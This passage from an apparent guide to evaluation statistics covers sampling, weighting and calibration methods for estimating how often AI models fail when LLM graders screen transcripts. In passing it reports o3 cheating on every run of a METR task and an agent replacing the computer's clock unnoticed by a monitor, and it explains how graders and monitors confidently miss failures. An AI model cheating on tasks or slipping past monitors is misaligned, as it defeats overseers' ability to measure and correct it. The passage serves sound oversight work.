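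estimated rate = W₁f₁ + W₂f₂ + W₃f₃ + W₄f₄.

Here W is a band's share (0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.90 in the example) and f is the proportion of failures among the transcripts reviewers read in that band. The variance (the squared standard error) is the sum of W²S²/n over the bands, where n is the number of reviews in a band and S is the standard deviation of its labels. For a band with failure rate p, S is √(p(1 − p)).

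As Choi and colleagues point out, the formula uses the scores only to divide the transcripts into bands, not as probabilities. A badly calibrated grader can therefore still be useful if failures are more common in some bands than in others. If the grader is useless, the bands don't help, but the team's estimate remains unbiased.

The simplest way to divide the reviews is in proportion to band size, which gives 8, 8, 24 and 360 reviews from the highest band to the lowest. This lowers the standard error from 0.74 to 0.60 points without adding reviews.

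### Neyman allocation

Proportional allocation is still inefficient, because eight reviews are too few for a band in which 60% of transcripts are failures. The best allocation minimizes the sum of W²S²/n across bands for a fixed total number of reviews. One more review in a band reduces the variance by about W²S²/n². If this reduction were larger in one band than in another, moving a review to that band would improve the estimate, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal in every band. This happens when n is proportional to W × S, or equivalently to the band's size times its standard deviation. *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces this rule, known as Neyman allocation, to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman.

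In the worked example, multiplying each stratum's size by its standard deviation gives 98, 80, 102 and 635. Dividing 400 reviews in those proportions gives the strata 43, 35, 45 and 277 reviews.

| Score band | Transcripts | Proportional | Equal | Neyman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and above | 200 | 8 | 100 | 43 |
| 0.5 to below 0.8 | 200 | 8 | 100 | 35 |
| 0.2 to below 0.5 | 600 | 24 | 100 | 45 |
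| Below 0.2 | 9,000 | 360 | 100 | 277 |
| Standard error (points) | | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Failures reviewers expect to find | | 9 | 84 | 36 |

Under Neyman allocation, 322 of the 400 reviews go to transcripts that the grader did not flag, even though reviewers expect to find only about three failures there. The bottom band makes up 90% of the set, so any error in its estimated failure rate carries over almost in full to the overall estimate. Each failure that reviewers find among its 277 sampled transcripts represents about 32 in the band and adds 0.32 percentage points to the estimate, while a failure in the top band represents fewer than five. With equal allocation, reviewers would find more than twice as many failures, which would suit a team that wants examples, but the estimate of the overall failure rate would be less accurate.

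Even the best division of reviews can leave the estimate too imprecise for some decisions. With a standard error of 0.46 percentage points, the team cannot reliably distinguish a true rate of 2.23% from a limit of 2%. To have even a 50% chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is above the limit, the team would need roughly 2,500 reviews, including all 400 flagged transcripts.

Neyman allocation does not always help as much as it does here. Choi and colleagues tested the designs on GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known correct answers, and grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence. They repeated each design 5,000 times. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points for equal allocation, 2.46 for proportional and 2.41 for Neyman. By the formula above, a simple random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Most of the answers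 fell in one or two confidence bands, so equal allocation did badly and Neyman allocation was only slightly better than proportional.

### Finding the band rates

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates in the bands, which the team is trying to measure, but it can guess them from the grader's scores. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using existing human labels for 19 question-answering systems from 2022. Compared with proportional allocation, the change in squared error ranged from a 49.5% reduction for one system to a 71.7% increase for another. In the worst case, the scores in the top band were almost exactly 1, so the rule cut the band's quota from 25 labels to five, even though humans had approved only 77% of those answers. The same risk arises when a safety grader gives thousands of transcripts a score near zero.

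Another option is to borrow the rates from an earlier model's evaluation. Wrong rates make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, provided every band still gets some reviews. If the team in the example believed the bottom band's failure rate was 0.05% instead of 0.5%, it would read only 167 transcripts there. The standard error would be 0.52 points, still lower than under proportional allocation. If the team believed the rate was zero, it would read no transcripts in that band, and the estimate would leave out 45 failures.

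A pilot can also supply the failure rates. Choi and colleagues first label ten items in each band and use the results to divide the remaining budget. Ten transcripts from the bottom band will usually contain no failures, and that band would then get no more reviews under the formula. They avoid this by adding half a failure to the count and one to the number of reviews, so that zero in ten becomes 0.5/11, or 4.5%. If a pilot in the worked example found 6, 2, 0 and 0 failures in the four bands, the rule would assign them 16, 13, 20 and 311 of the other 360 reviews.

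Pooling the pilot labels with the later ones biases the estimate. If a band's pilot happens to find no failures, the band gets fewer further reviews, so the pilot counts heavily in its average. If the pilot happens to find several, the band gets more reviews, which dilute the pilot's result. Estimates that start too low therefore tend to stay low, while those that start too high get corrected. Liu and colleagues found that pooling after a pilot produced biases of up to 1.83 points, and that 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 91% of samples, depending on the system.

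The unbiased method of Choi and colleagues is to count the pilot transcripts as themselves and use only the later sample to estimate the rest of the band. If a band has N transcripts, and the pilot covers m of them and finds x failures, the estimated number of failures in the band is

x + (N − m) × (failure rate in the later sample).

This makes less use of the pilot labels. In the example above, the standard error would be about 0.53 points, lower than the 0.60 from proportional allocation but higher than the ideal 0.46. If the bands differ less, the pilot may not be worthwhile. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues, allocation learned from a pilot did not beat proportional allocation for any of the 19 systems when they used this unbiased estimator. They recommend starting with proportional sampling within score bands, which seems right for a team with no earlier results. A team with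 good reason to think its failures are concentrated in small bands should move some reviews there.

### When reviewers find few failures or none

The usual standard error can be badly wrong when failures are rare. In the worked example, the 277 transcripts from the bottom band have about a one-in-four chance of containing no failures. If that happens and the other bands have the expected 26, 7 and 1 failures, the team would estimate a rate of 1.74%. The standard error would be only 0.24 points, because a band with no observed failures appears to have no variation. The resulting 95% interval ends at 2.21%, just below the true rate.

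For a simple random sample, exact binomial limits are safer than those from the usual method. The upper limit is the failure rate at which reviewers would have only a 2.5% chance of finding so few failures, and the lower limit is the rate at which they would have the same chance of finding so many. For nine failures in 400 reviews, the exact limits are 1.0% and 4.2%. The usual method gives 0.8% and 3.7%, so it understates how high the rate might be.

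When reviewers find no failures at all, the calculation becomes very simple. If the true rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen transcripts are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n transcripts contains no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. If a team reads 300 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and finds no failures, the upper limit is about 1%. Among 9,600 unflagged transcripts, that could mean up to 96 missed failures. With 160 confirmed failures among the flagged transcripts, the grader's sensitivity could be as low as 160 / (160 + 96), or 62.5%.

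A random sample can contain no failures even when the grader has missed many. In the worked example, 63 of the 9,600 unflagged transcripts are failures, and a random sample of 300 will miss all of them about 14% of the time. A team that then reported "no missed failures found" would be accurate, but the grader would still have missed more than a quarter of all failures, so the team should also report the upper limit on the number missed. Lowering that limit to ten would take a sample of about 2,500 transcripts with no failures among them.

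### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years in large lawsuits, where each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones, often with software that ranks or classifies them. An elusion test checks a random sample of the discarded documents, and the share that turns out to be relevant is the elusion rate. In the worked example, the elusion rate is 63 / 9,600, or 0.66%. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic evidence, explains that the test is popular because, when relevant documents are very rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to give a useful estimate of recall.

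Courts have also encouraged elusion tests for simpler methods, such as keyword searches. Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* describes a US judge who accepted the parties' agreement to use keyword searches but recommended an elusion test of the results. The law firm Sidley reports on a patent dispute over neck-worn fans in which an order required the plaintiff to run one. The discarded pile included documents that matched no search term and documents that matched one but that the plaintiff's reviewers had judged irrelevant. Evaluators could likewise add flagged transcripts that a reviewer dismissed to the pile they sample, since those may also contain failures.

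The precision lawyers quote for the test can be misleading. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that estimates elusion to within 2 points with 95% confidence. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that quoting these figures implies the same precision for recall. They say the margin of error for recall is several times larger, so a sample of that size may expose a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

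In the worked example, a team that read 2,399 of the unflagged transcripts, a quarter of them, would typically estimate that the grader missed 63 failures, give or take 27. Since there are 160 failures among the flagged transcripts, sensitivity could be anywhere from 64% to 82%.

Small samples give much less reliable estimates of recall. Webber gives an example in which a search retrieves 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 among the 100,000 documents it does not retrieve, so its true recall is 25%. If reviewers check 100 documents from each group, the average estimate is 31%. This average is too high because recall is a ratio, so chance errors in the number of missed documents do not cancel out. About one sample in 20 contains no missed documents, which gives an estimate of 100%. Webber points out that people who test their own system and report only this estimate have an incentive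 to keep the sample small.

The test also doesn't check the documents that the search retrieved. ACEDS warns that a team relying on an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well. This is easy for evaluators, since most of them read the flags anyway. Reading all 400 flags and 300 random unflagged transcripts gives a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points for the failure rate. Neyman allocation gives almost the same standard error with 400 reviews in total, so the benefit of the other 300 is a complete list of the confirmed failures among the flags. That may well be worth the time if the team plans to report those failures individually.

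### Repeated runs of the same task

Evaluators usually run each task several times, and runs of the same task tend to be similar. For example, o3 cheated in every run of one METR task. In the refusal study by Dubois and colleagues, an evaluation on the Cybench hacking puzzles produced 400 transcripts from only 40 puzzles, each attempted ten times.

The formulas above still hold if the team draws individual transcripts at random and wants the failure rate only for the set it drew them from. The similarity between runs of the same task matters when reviewers choose whole tasks and read every run, or when the team wants to estimate how the model would behave on other tasks of the same kind. In both cases, a second run of a task adds less information than the first run of a new one.

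Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

Here m is the number of runs that reviewers read per task, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. Suppose the 10,000 transcripts in the worked example came from running each of 1,000 tasks ten times, and ρ is 0.5. If reviewers picked 40 tasks at random and read all ten runs of each, the design effect would be 5.5. Their 400 reviews would give only as much precision as about 73 independent ones, and the standard error would rise from 0.74 to 1.7 points. If they instead read one run from each of 400 tasks, the standard error would stay at 0.74 points.

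A team that wants to estimate a failure rate should spread its reviews over as many tasks as possible. If it reviews several runs per task, it should calculate the standard error from the variation between tasks. When every task has the same number of reviewed runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the tasks' failure rates divided by the square root of the number of tasks.

Repeated runs of the same task also affect the rule of three. Suppose 300 clean transcripts are ten runs each of 30 tasks, and each task either always triggers the failure or never does. The transcripts then amount to 30 observations, so the upper limit on the share of tasks that trigger the failure is about 10%, not 1%.

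### How many transcripts to read

So far the number of reviews has depended on how much time the team had. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, instead calculates how many reviews a target precision requires. In Kim's design, the grader first rates everything, and people then rate a random subsample with known inclusion probabilities. The estimate combines the grader's ratings with the human corrections to them. Because the evaluator controls the sampling, the estimate remains valid for large samples even if the grader predicts human ratings badly.

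The evaluator begins with n*, the number of human reviews that would give the desired precision without a grader. It also needs R², the proportion of the variation in human ratings that the grader's ratings account for. If the grader rates N items, Kim's variance formula can be rearranged to give the number of human reviews:

n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.7. If the grader rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. Having the grader rate more items helps less and less, because the number of human reviews, n, cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), which is 60 here. When R² is close to zero, the grader saves almost no human work, however many items it rates.

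In the worked example, the score bands account for about 35% of the variation in the labels. By Kim's formula, a stratified sample needs about 265 reviews to match the precision of a simple random sample of 400. That reduction is useful, but smaller than one might expect from the grader's 97% accuracy, because accuracy doesn't predict the reduction well when failures are rare.

Kim also lets the sampling rate differ between groups. With two groups of 500 items, an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other, and n* again at 200, the smallest design needs 94 reviews, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. For the same precision, a single rate for both groups would need about 101 by Kim's formula, and a poor division between them would need 195. Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both groups. This is far from true of score bands when failures are rare, so Neyman allocation is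 a better choice for them.

The design's weak point is R², which has to be estimated from earlier data or a pilot. If the pilot overestimates R², the team will plan too few reviews and miss its target precision. This is more likely when failures are rare, because a random pilot of 100 transcripts in the worked example would contain only about two failures. Kim suggests using a deliberately low value or trying a range of values. With an R² of 0.1 instead of 0.35, the team would plan for about 360 reviews instead of 265.

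## Selecting transcripts by uncertainty or margin

Neyman allocation assigns most reviews to transcripts that the grader confidently passed, where reviewers find very few mistakes. A team that wants to improve its grader often reviews the transcripts whose verdicts could easily have gone the other way instead. Dubois and colleagues recommend reviewing low-confidence verdicts and scores near the threshold, because these can reveal ambiguous categories and unclear boundaries in the rubric. This can find many of the grader's mistakes quickly, but it badly distorts estimates of how often the model fails.

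### Least confidence, margin and entropy

Suppose a grader gives a transcript a probability p of showing the failure, which leaves 1 − p for no failure. Three measures of uncertainty are common:

- Least confidence is one minus the probability of the likelier verdict: 1 − max(p, 1 − p).
- The margin is the difference between the two probabilities: |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|. A smaller margin means more uncertainty.
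- Entropy, which comes from information theory, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5.

All three depend only on how far p is from 0.5, so they rank transcripts in the same order. Ranking by distance from the threshold, |p − t|, also gives that order if t is 0.5.

With any other threshold, the orders differ. If a team lowers its threshold to 0.2, for example, a slightly different rubric might have left a transcript scored 0.22 unflagged. Entropy and least confidence would still put a transcript scored 0.5 first, although its flag is much less likely to change. Distance from the threshold is therefore the better guide for a team that wants to know whether its threshold is in the right place.

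The measures also differ when the grader chooses among several categories. Least confidence is then one minus the highest probability, the margin is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ over all categories. The three invented transcripts below use the four refusal categories from Dubois and colleagues.

| Transcript | None | Partial | Indirect | Persistent | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
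|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.07 | 1.58 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.92 |

A reviewer who could read only one transcript would choose A if ranking by margin, B by least confidence and C by entropy. Transcript A would help the team decide where partial refusal begins. Transcript C is more likely to fit none of the categories well.

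### Disagreement between graders

A team with several graders can also look for transcripts on which the graders disagree. CAISI's system averages the confidences of three reviewer models and uses a cut-off of 5. A transcript with confidences of 5, 5 and 5 and one with confidences of 10, 4 and 1 both average exactly 5, but their standard deviations are 0 and 3.7. The second transcript is more useful for repairing a rubric, because wide disagreement is often a sign that a rule has more than one reasonable reading.

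CAISI uses the average because it gives a finer-grained confidence score and reduces the effect of an occasional error by a single model. The average can also hide a correct detection when only one model notices a subtle trick. Confidences of 10, 2 and 2 average 4.7, which is too low for CAISI to report the case, even though one model gave it the highest possible confidence. A team that reports by average should therefore also read some transcripts to which any single model gave a high score.

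### Origins in active learning

Selection by uncertainty comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that people should label. Lewis and Gale (1994) coined the term "uncertainty sampling" in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. They wanted to train classifiers to recognise ten topics among 319,463 news headlines. Each topic covered fewer than one headline in 200, so a random sample small enough for people to label would have contained very few examples of it.

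Their program started with three headlines on the topic. In each round it picked four more, two that the classifier scored just above 0.5 and two just below, got labels for them and retrained the classifier. After 249 rounds it had used about 1,000 labels. The method reduced the number of labels needed to reach a given level of effectiveness by a factor of up to 500.

Lewis and Gale also tried labelling the headlines with the highest scores, which is like checking only the most strongly flagged transcripts. They warned that this works less well as the classifier improves and tends to pick redundant examples. They also described an older method, query by committee, in which a person labels an example only when two classifiers disagree. Using one classifier is simpler, but they acknowledged that it underestimates the true uncertainty.

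Lewis and Gale used the headlines their program selected to build a better classifier, but they measured its performance on a separate, randomly chosen set of 51,991 headlines. They also noted that the frequency of a rare class is hard to estimate, and harder still when the labelled examples are not a random sample.

An evaluator who wants to repair a grader has much the same purpose as Lewis and Gale, but is improving a rubric rather than a trained classifier. Their classifier changed after every four labels, and so did the set of headlines it was uncertain about. A grader with a fixed rubric will keep producing the same list of uncertain transcripts, so it is probably better to read a small batch, revise the rubric and rescore the transcripts than to read 400 from a single list.

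### Near-threshold reading in the worked example

If a grader is calibrated and its threshold is 0.5, a flag on a transcript scored p is wrong with probability 1 − p, and a pass is wrong with probability p. The chance of a wrong verdict is therefore the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is the least-confidence measure. This chance is highest near the threshold, so reviewers who start with the transcripts closest to it will find more errors, on average, than they could by using the scores in any other way.

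The grader in the worked example makes 303 errors, of which 240 are false alarms and 63 are missed failures. Suppose reviewers take half their transcripts from each side of the threshold, as Lewis and Gale did. They read all 200 transcripts scored from 0.5 to 0.8 and 200 of the 600 scored from 0.2 to 0.5. The first 200 contain 160 false alarms and the other 200 contain about six missed failures, or about 166 errors in total.

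| The 400 transcripts that reviewers read | Grader errors found | Missed failures among them | Failures found | Failures as a share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 2 or 3 | 9 | 2.2% |
| 200 on each side of the threshold | 166 | 6 | 46 | 11.5% |
| All the flags | 240 | 0 | 160 | 40% |

Reading transcripts near the threshold finds nearly 14 times as many errors as reading transcripts at random. But averaging the labels without weights would give a failure rate of 11.5%, about five times the true 2.23%, because the sample leaves out the 9,000 transcripts in which failures are rarest. The sample also misses the 45 failures in those transcripts. Weighting cannot correct the estimate, because transcripts outside the two chosen bands had no chance of being selected.

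Taking half from each side of the threshold matters here. If the scores were spread evenly within each band, the 400 transcripts closest to 0.5 would include 300 below the threshold and 100 above it, and reviewers would find about 89 errors.

In this example, reading all the flags finds more errors (240) than reading near the threshold, because the grader's scores are badly calibrated. In the top band, 40% of verdicts are wrong, compared with 3% in the band just below the threshold. If the team replaced each score with the share of failures in its band, the top band would move to 60% and become the most uncertain of the four. Unlike reading the flags, near-threshold reading finds a few missed failures, but it may be slower because borderline transcripts usually take longer to judge.

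### Where the scores come from

How well this works depends on what the score measures. The grader can output its confidence as a number. A language model also assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or word fragment), so the team can instead look up the probability of "yes" where the verdict appears. The team can also run the same grader several times and count the votes, or combine different models, as CAISI does.

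In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) compared the three methods that need only one model. Seven open models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters gave yes-or-no verdicts on students' science answers. For the repeated-runs method, each model graded every answer five times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that matched the majority.

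The study measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE). The researchers sorted the verdicts into ten bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. They also computed the AUC, which is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones.

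| Source of the confidence | Average ECE, all seven models | AUC on three datasets, four larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the grader | 0.166 | 0.61 to 0.64 |
| Five repeated runs | 0.229 | 0.54 to 0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.62 to 0.66 |

For choosing which transcripts to read first, how well a method ranks the verdicts matters more than its exact numbers. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend stated confidence because it is the best calibrated, but in the larger models, token probabilities ranked the verdicts slightly better on two of the three datasets. None of the methods ranked them very well, and repeated runs, which cost five times as much, did worst.

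The scores also bunched together. Of the confidences from the two single-run methods, 86% were above 0.8. With repeated runs, 89.5% of the votes were unanimous and only 4.5% split three to two. If the same shares held for 10,000 transcripts, 450 would be tied at three to two. A team with time to check 400 should pick them at random from the 450, because the first 400 listed may come mostly from one task or one model.

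Bunching also affects what CAISI's cut-off means. CAISI does not explain how it averages in a reviewer model that reports nothing. If that model counts as zero, and the other models' confidences are mostly 8 or higher, requiring an average of 5 amounts to a majority vote. Two models at 8 and one at zero average 5.3, while one model at 10 and two at zero average 3.3.

### Calibration on new tasks and models

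Language-model graders have tended to be overconfident. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 of them on JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs of responses in which one is correct and the other is subtly wrong. When the graders stated their own confidence, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 12 percentage points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 18 and GPT-4.1 at 26. Other sources of confidence did not reduce GPT-4o's error, which was 39 points with stated confidence, 47 with ten repeated runs and 45 with token probabilities.

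Newer models have since overtaken all of these. The more accurate graders in the test were mostly better calibrated, so current graders may well be better calibrated too. But when *ConfidenceBench* (2026) measured the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 questions, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. This is only indirect evidence about graders, because the models were answering questions rather than grading transcripts.

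Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, audited 13 language-model judges on eight kinds of task. They report an average Brier score of 0.414 for the eight main judges, all small open models. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1. A judge that always said 50% would score 0.25, so these judges' probabilities were, on average, much less accurate than a constant 50%.

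Afrin and Shihab then fitted a standard correction to each judge's scores on one task and applied it to another. It made the scores worse in 34% of cases. A simpler correction, fitted to 16 labels from the new task, made them worse in 9%. Evaluators starting a new evaluation should therefore use a few labels from it to check the scores, even if the grader was well calibrated on the previous one.

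These corrections normally preserve the order of the scores, so they can't improve a grader's poor ranking of transcripts. They can still change which transcripts count as uncertain, as they would in the worked example.

How well confidence ranks errors also varies between tasks. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. They used seven sets of text rated on graded scales. The AUC of Jev's confidence was 0.49 on student essays, no better than chance, and between 0.57 and 0.70 on the other six sets. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports higher figures for the same product, 0.76 in one test and 0.84 on pairs of responses matched for style. In another of that paper's tasks, judging prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge tested was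 confident but close to chance.

A low ECE can be misleading when failures are rare. Suppose the average scores in the worked example's four bands are 0.9, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.01. These scores are too high by 30, 45, 32 and 0.5 percentage points, but the ECE is only about 4 points because 90% of the transcripts are in the bottom band. A team that looked only at the ECE would think its grader was well calibrated and would not notice that transcripts scored around 0.65 fail only 20% of the time.

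Confident errors are worth counting separately. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tests guard models (classifiers that screen for harmful content), reports the share of examples that each model misclassifies with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable than that of the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard.

### Confident errors

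Even a perfectly calibrated grader can score some failures far from the threshold. Suppose the grader in the worked example gave every transcript in the bottom band a score of 0.005. Those scores would be perfectly calibrated, but a team that read only uncertain transcripts would miss the 45 failures in that band.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, measured this problem in Jev, a safety judge. They accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was at least 0.93 and sent the rest, 19.4% of responses, to a stronger judge, much as an evaluator might send uncertain transcripts to people. On a test set with human labels, Jev's expected calibration error was only 0.014, but it confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%). It never confidently flagged a harmless response, so all of its confident errors would lower the measured failure rate.

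Raising the confidence requirement to 0.99 cut the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, or about five, but flagged 63% of all responses for a second review. At that rate, a team would have to read 6,300 of every 10,000 transcripts.

Graders often make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more. Lee and colleagues found that, at the same rate of second looks, the guard models Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard confidently passed 15 and 16 of the 30 responses that Jev had missed. If Llama-Guard-3's errors had been independent of Jev's, the two would have had about three errors in common. In a separate set of responses, no language-model judge, including frontier models, caught more than one of ten confident misses by Jev that people had labelled.

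Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern with graders from several companies. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each of the seven sets with graded scales and compared them with the verdicts of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% they would expect if the errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the wrong answer 94.8% of the time. Perplexity's Decider, a second judge of Jev's type, repeated it 86.5% of the time, against an expected 47.9%.

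Some of these errors may stem from disagreement among the human raters rather than from the judges. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about. But the judges also repeated Jev's errors on some items where the raters were unanimous, which disagreement can't explain.

Selecting transcripts on which graders disagree will miss any mistake that every grader makes. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Running one grader several times is weaker still, since a grader that misreads a rule will probably misread it each time. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), which tested question answering, vote shares were no better than chance at separating correct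 answers from confidently wrong ones, and stated confidence did somewhat better.

Training a model against a judge can make the judge's confident errors a larger share of the model's remaining failures. Lee and colleagues trained two small chat models with Jev's probabilities as the reward. The share of responses that were both harmful and confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, but in most runs it fell more slowly than the harm Jev could detect, so the remaining harm shifted away from the threshold. If a developer trains a model against a judge similar to the evaluator's grader, checking transcripts near the threshold may find few of the model's remaining failures.

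Failures that the rubric does not describe can also cause confident misses. If an agent does something harmful that fits none of the listed categories, the rubric gives the grader no basis for even a middling score. In METR's tests, the monitor gave the lowest possible score to the agent that replaced the computer's clock. An "other" category like CAISI's lets the grader report such behaviour, but it helps only if the grader detects that something is wrong.

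Reviewers can also choose transcripts by features unrelated to the grader's score. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps and at models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also recommend comparing language-model graders with simpler methods such as keyword searches, which make many mistakes but are unlikely to make the same ones as a language-model grader.

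### Reserving reviews for random reading

The most general safeguard is to spend part of the budget on random transcripts. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, give a simple way to combine this with selection by uncertainty. If π_unc is the chance of selecting a transcript under an uncertainty rule and π_unif is the chance under uniform random sampling, the combined chance is

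π = (1 − ρ) π_unc + ρ π_unif.

Here ρ is the share of the budget used for reading randomly chosen transcripts. If ρ is above zero, every transcript has a known chance of selection, and with suitable weights the sample can give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate.

Random reading also protects the team from poor uncertainty scores. Li and colleagues tested this on survey data about approval of a presidential candidate. They trained a model on very little data, so its uncertainty estimates were unreliable. Choosing respondents by uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing them at random, while their mixture was more precise than either. They set ρ by estimating which value would give the smallest variance. They also allowed for errors in that estimate, which can move the sample closer to uniform when the uncertainty scores are doubtful.

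If the team in the worked example sets ρ at 0.25, it reads 300 transcripts near the threshold, half on each side, and 100 chosen at random from the full set. It finds about 127 of the grader's errors instead of 166, but every transcript, including the 9,000 in the bottom band, has at least a 1% chance of selection.

A reserve of 100 is too small to give much reassurance from a single evaluation, because it has only about a 36% chance of containing at least one of the 45 failures in the bottom band. If the team used the same reserve in six evaluations and such failures remained equally common, the chance of finding at least one would rise to about 93%. The team should therefore keep the random part of each sample separate and look at the results from all the evaluations together.

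Finding one failure of this kind can be as useful as finding many false alarms near the threshold. If several of the 45 failures have the same cause, the team can add that behaviour to the rubric, score all 10,000 transcripts again and find similar failures among the newly flagged transcripts.

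## Weighting the reviewed transcripts to recover the failure rate

Mixing random transcripts with uncertain ones gives every transcript a known chance of selection, but a plain average of the labels still gives the wrong failure rate. In the design at the end of the previous section, reviewers read about 300 transcripts near the threshold and 100 at random, and would find failures in about 9% of them, four times the true rate of 2.23%. The average is too high because a transcript scored between 0.5 and 0.8 has a 76% chance of selection, while one in the bottom band has a 1% chance. Weighting each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects this, so that one with a 1% chance counts as 100 transcripts.

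### Inverse-probability weighting

Suppose transcript i has a chance πᵢ of selection, and yᵢ is 1 if it is a failure and 0 if it is not. With N transcripts in the full set, the weighted estimate of the failure rate is

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the transcripts that reviewers read. The statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published this estimator in 1952.

The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over all possible samples. Let ξᵢ be 1 if the draw selects transcript i and 0 otherwise. The sum above then equals the sum of ξᵢyᵢ/πᵢ over all N transcripts. Only ξᵢ is random, and its average is πᵢ, so each term averages πᵢyᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ. The average of the sum is therefore the sum of the yᵢ, which is the number of failures in the set.

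This argument requires no assumptions about the grader, only that the evaluator knows each transcript's chance of being reviewed and that every chance is above zero. The stratified estimate from earlier is a special case in which each reviewed transcript is weighted by the number of transcripts in its band divided by the number reviewed in that band.

An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. If the evaluator makes a separate random draw for each transcript, the standard error is

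(1/N) × √( Σ yᵢ(1/πᵢ − 1) ),

with the sum now over all N transcripts. For the mixed sample above, this comes to 1.28 percentage points, compared with 0.73 if every transcript had the same 4% chance. Most of the error comes from the top score band. It holds 120 failures, but because its scores are far from the threshold, each has only a 1% chance of selection and counts as 100 when it turns up. A sample that is good for finding the grader's mistakes can therefore be poor for measuring the failure rate, even with the right weights.

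### Why weights cannot repair a top-400 list

If reviewers read only the 400 most uncertain transcripts, each of those has a selection chance of 1 and the rest have a chance of 0. Each failure they find therefore counts once. The near-threshold sample in the previous section contained about 46 failures, so the weighted estimate would be 0.46%. This estimate misses the other 177 failures because they had no chance of selection, and weights apply only to transcripts that someone has labeled.

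*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) derives the size of this bias. Its result implies that the estimated failure rate is too low, on average, by the number of failures among the transcripts with no chance of selection, divided by N. Here that is 1.77 percentage points. The team could not add this amount back, because calculating it would require reading the excluded transcripts.

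The team could instead trust the grader's verdicts on the 9,600 unread transcripts, but it would have no way of knowing whether the grader's errors cancelled out. The grader flagged 200 of these transcripts, so the team would count 46 + 200 = 246 failures, or 2.46%. This happens to be close to the true rate because the 200 flags include 80 false alarms, which nearly cancel the 57 failures that the grader missed among the unread transcripts.

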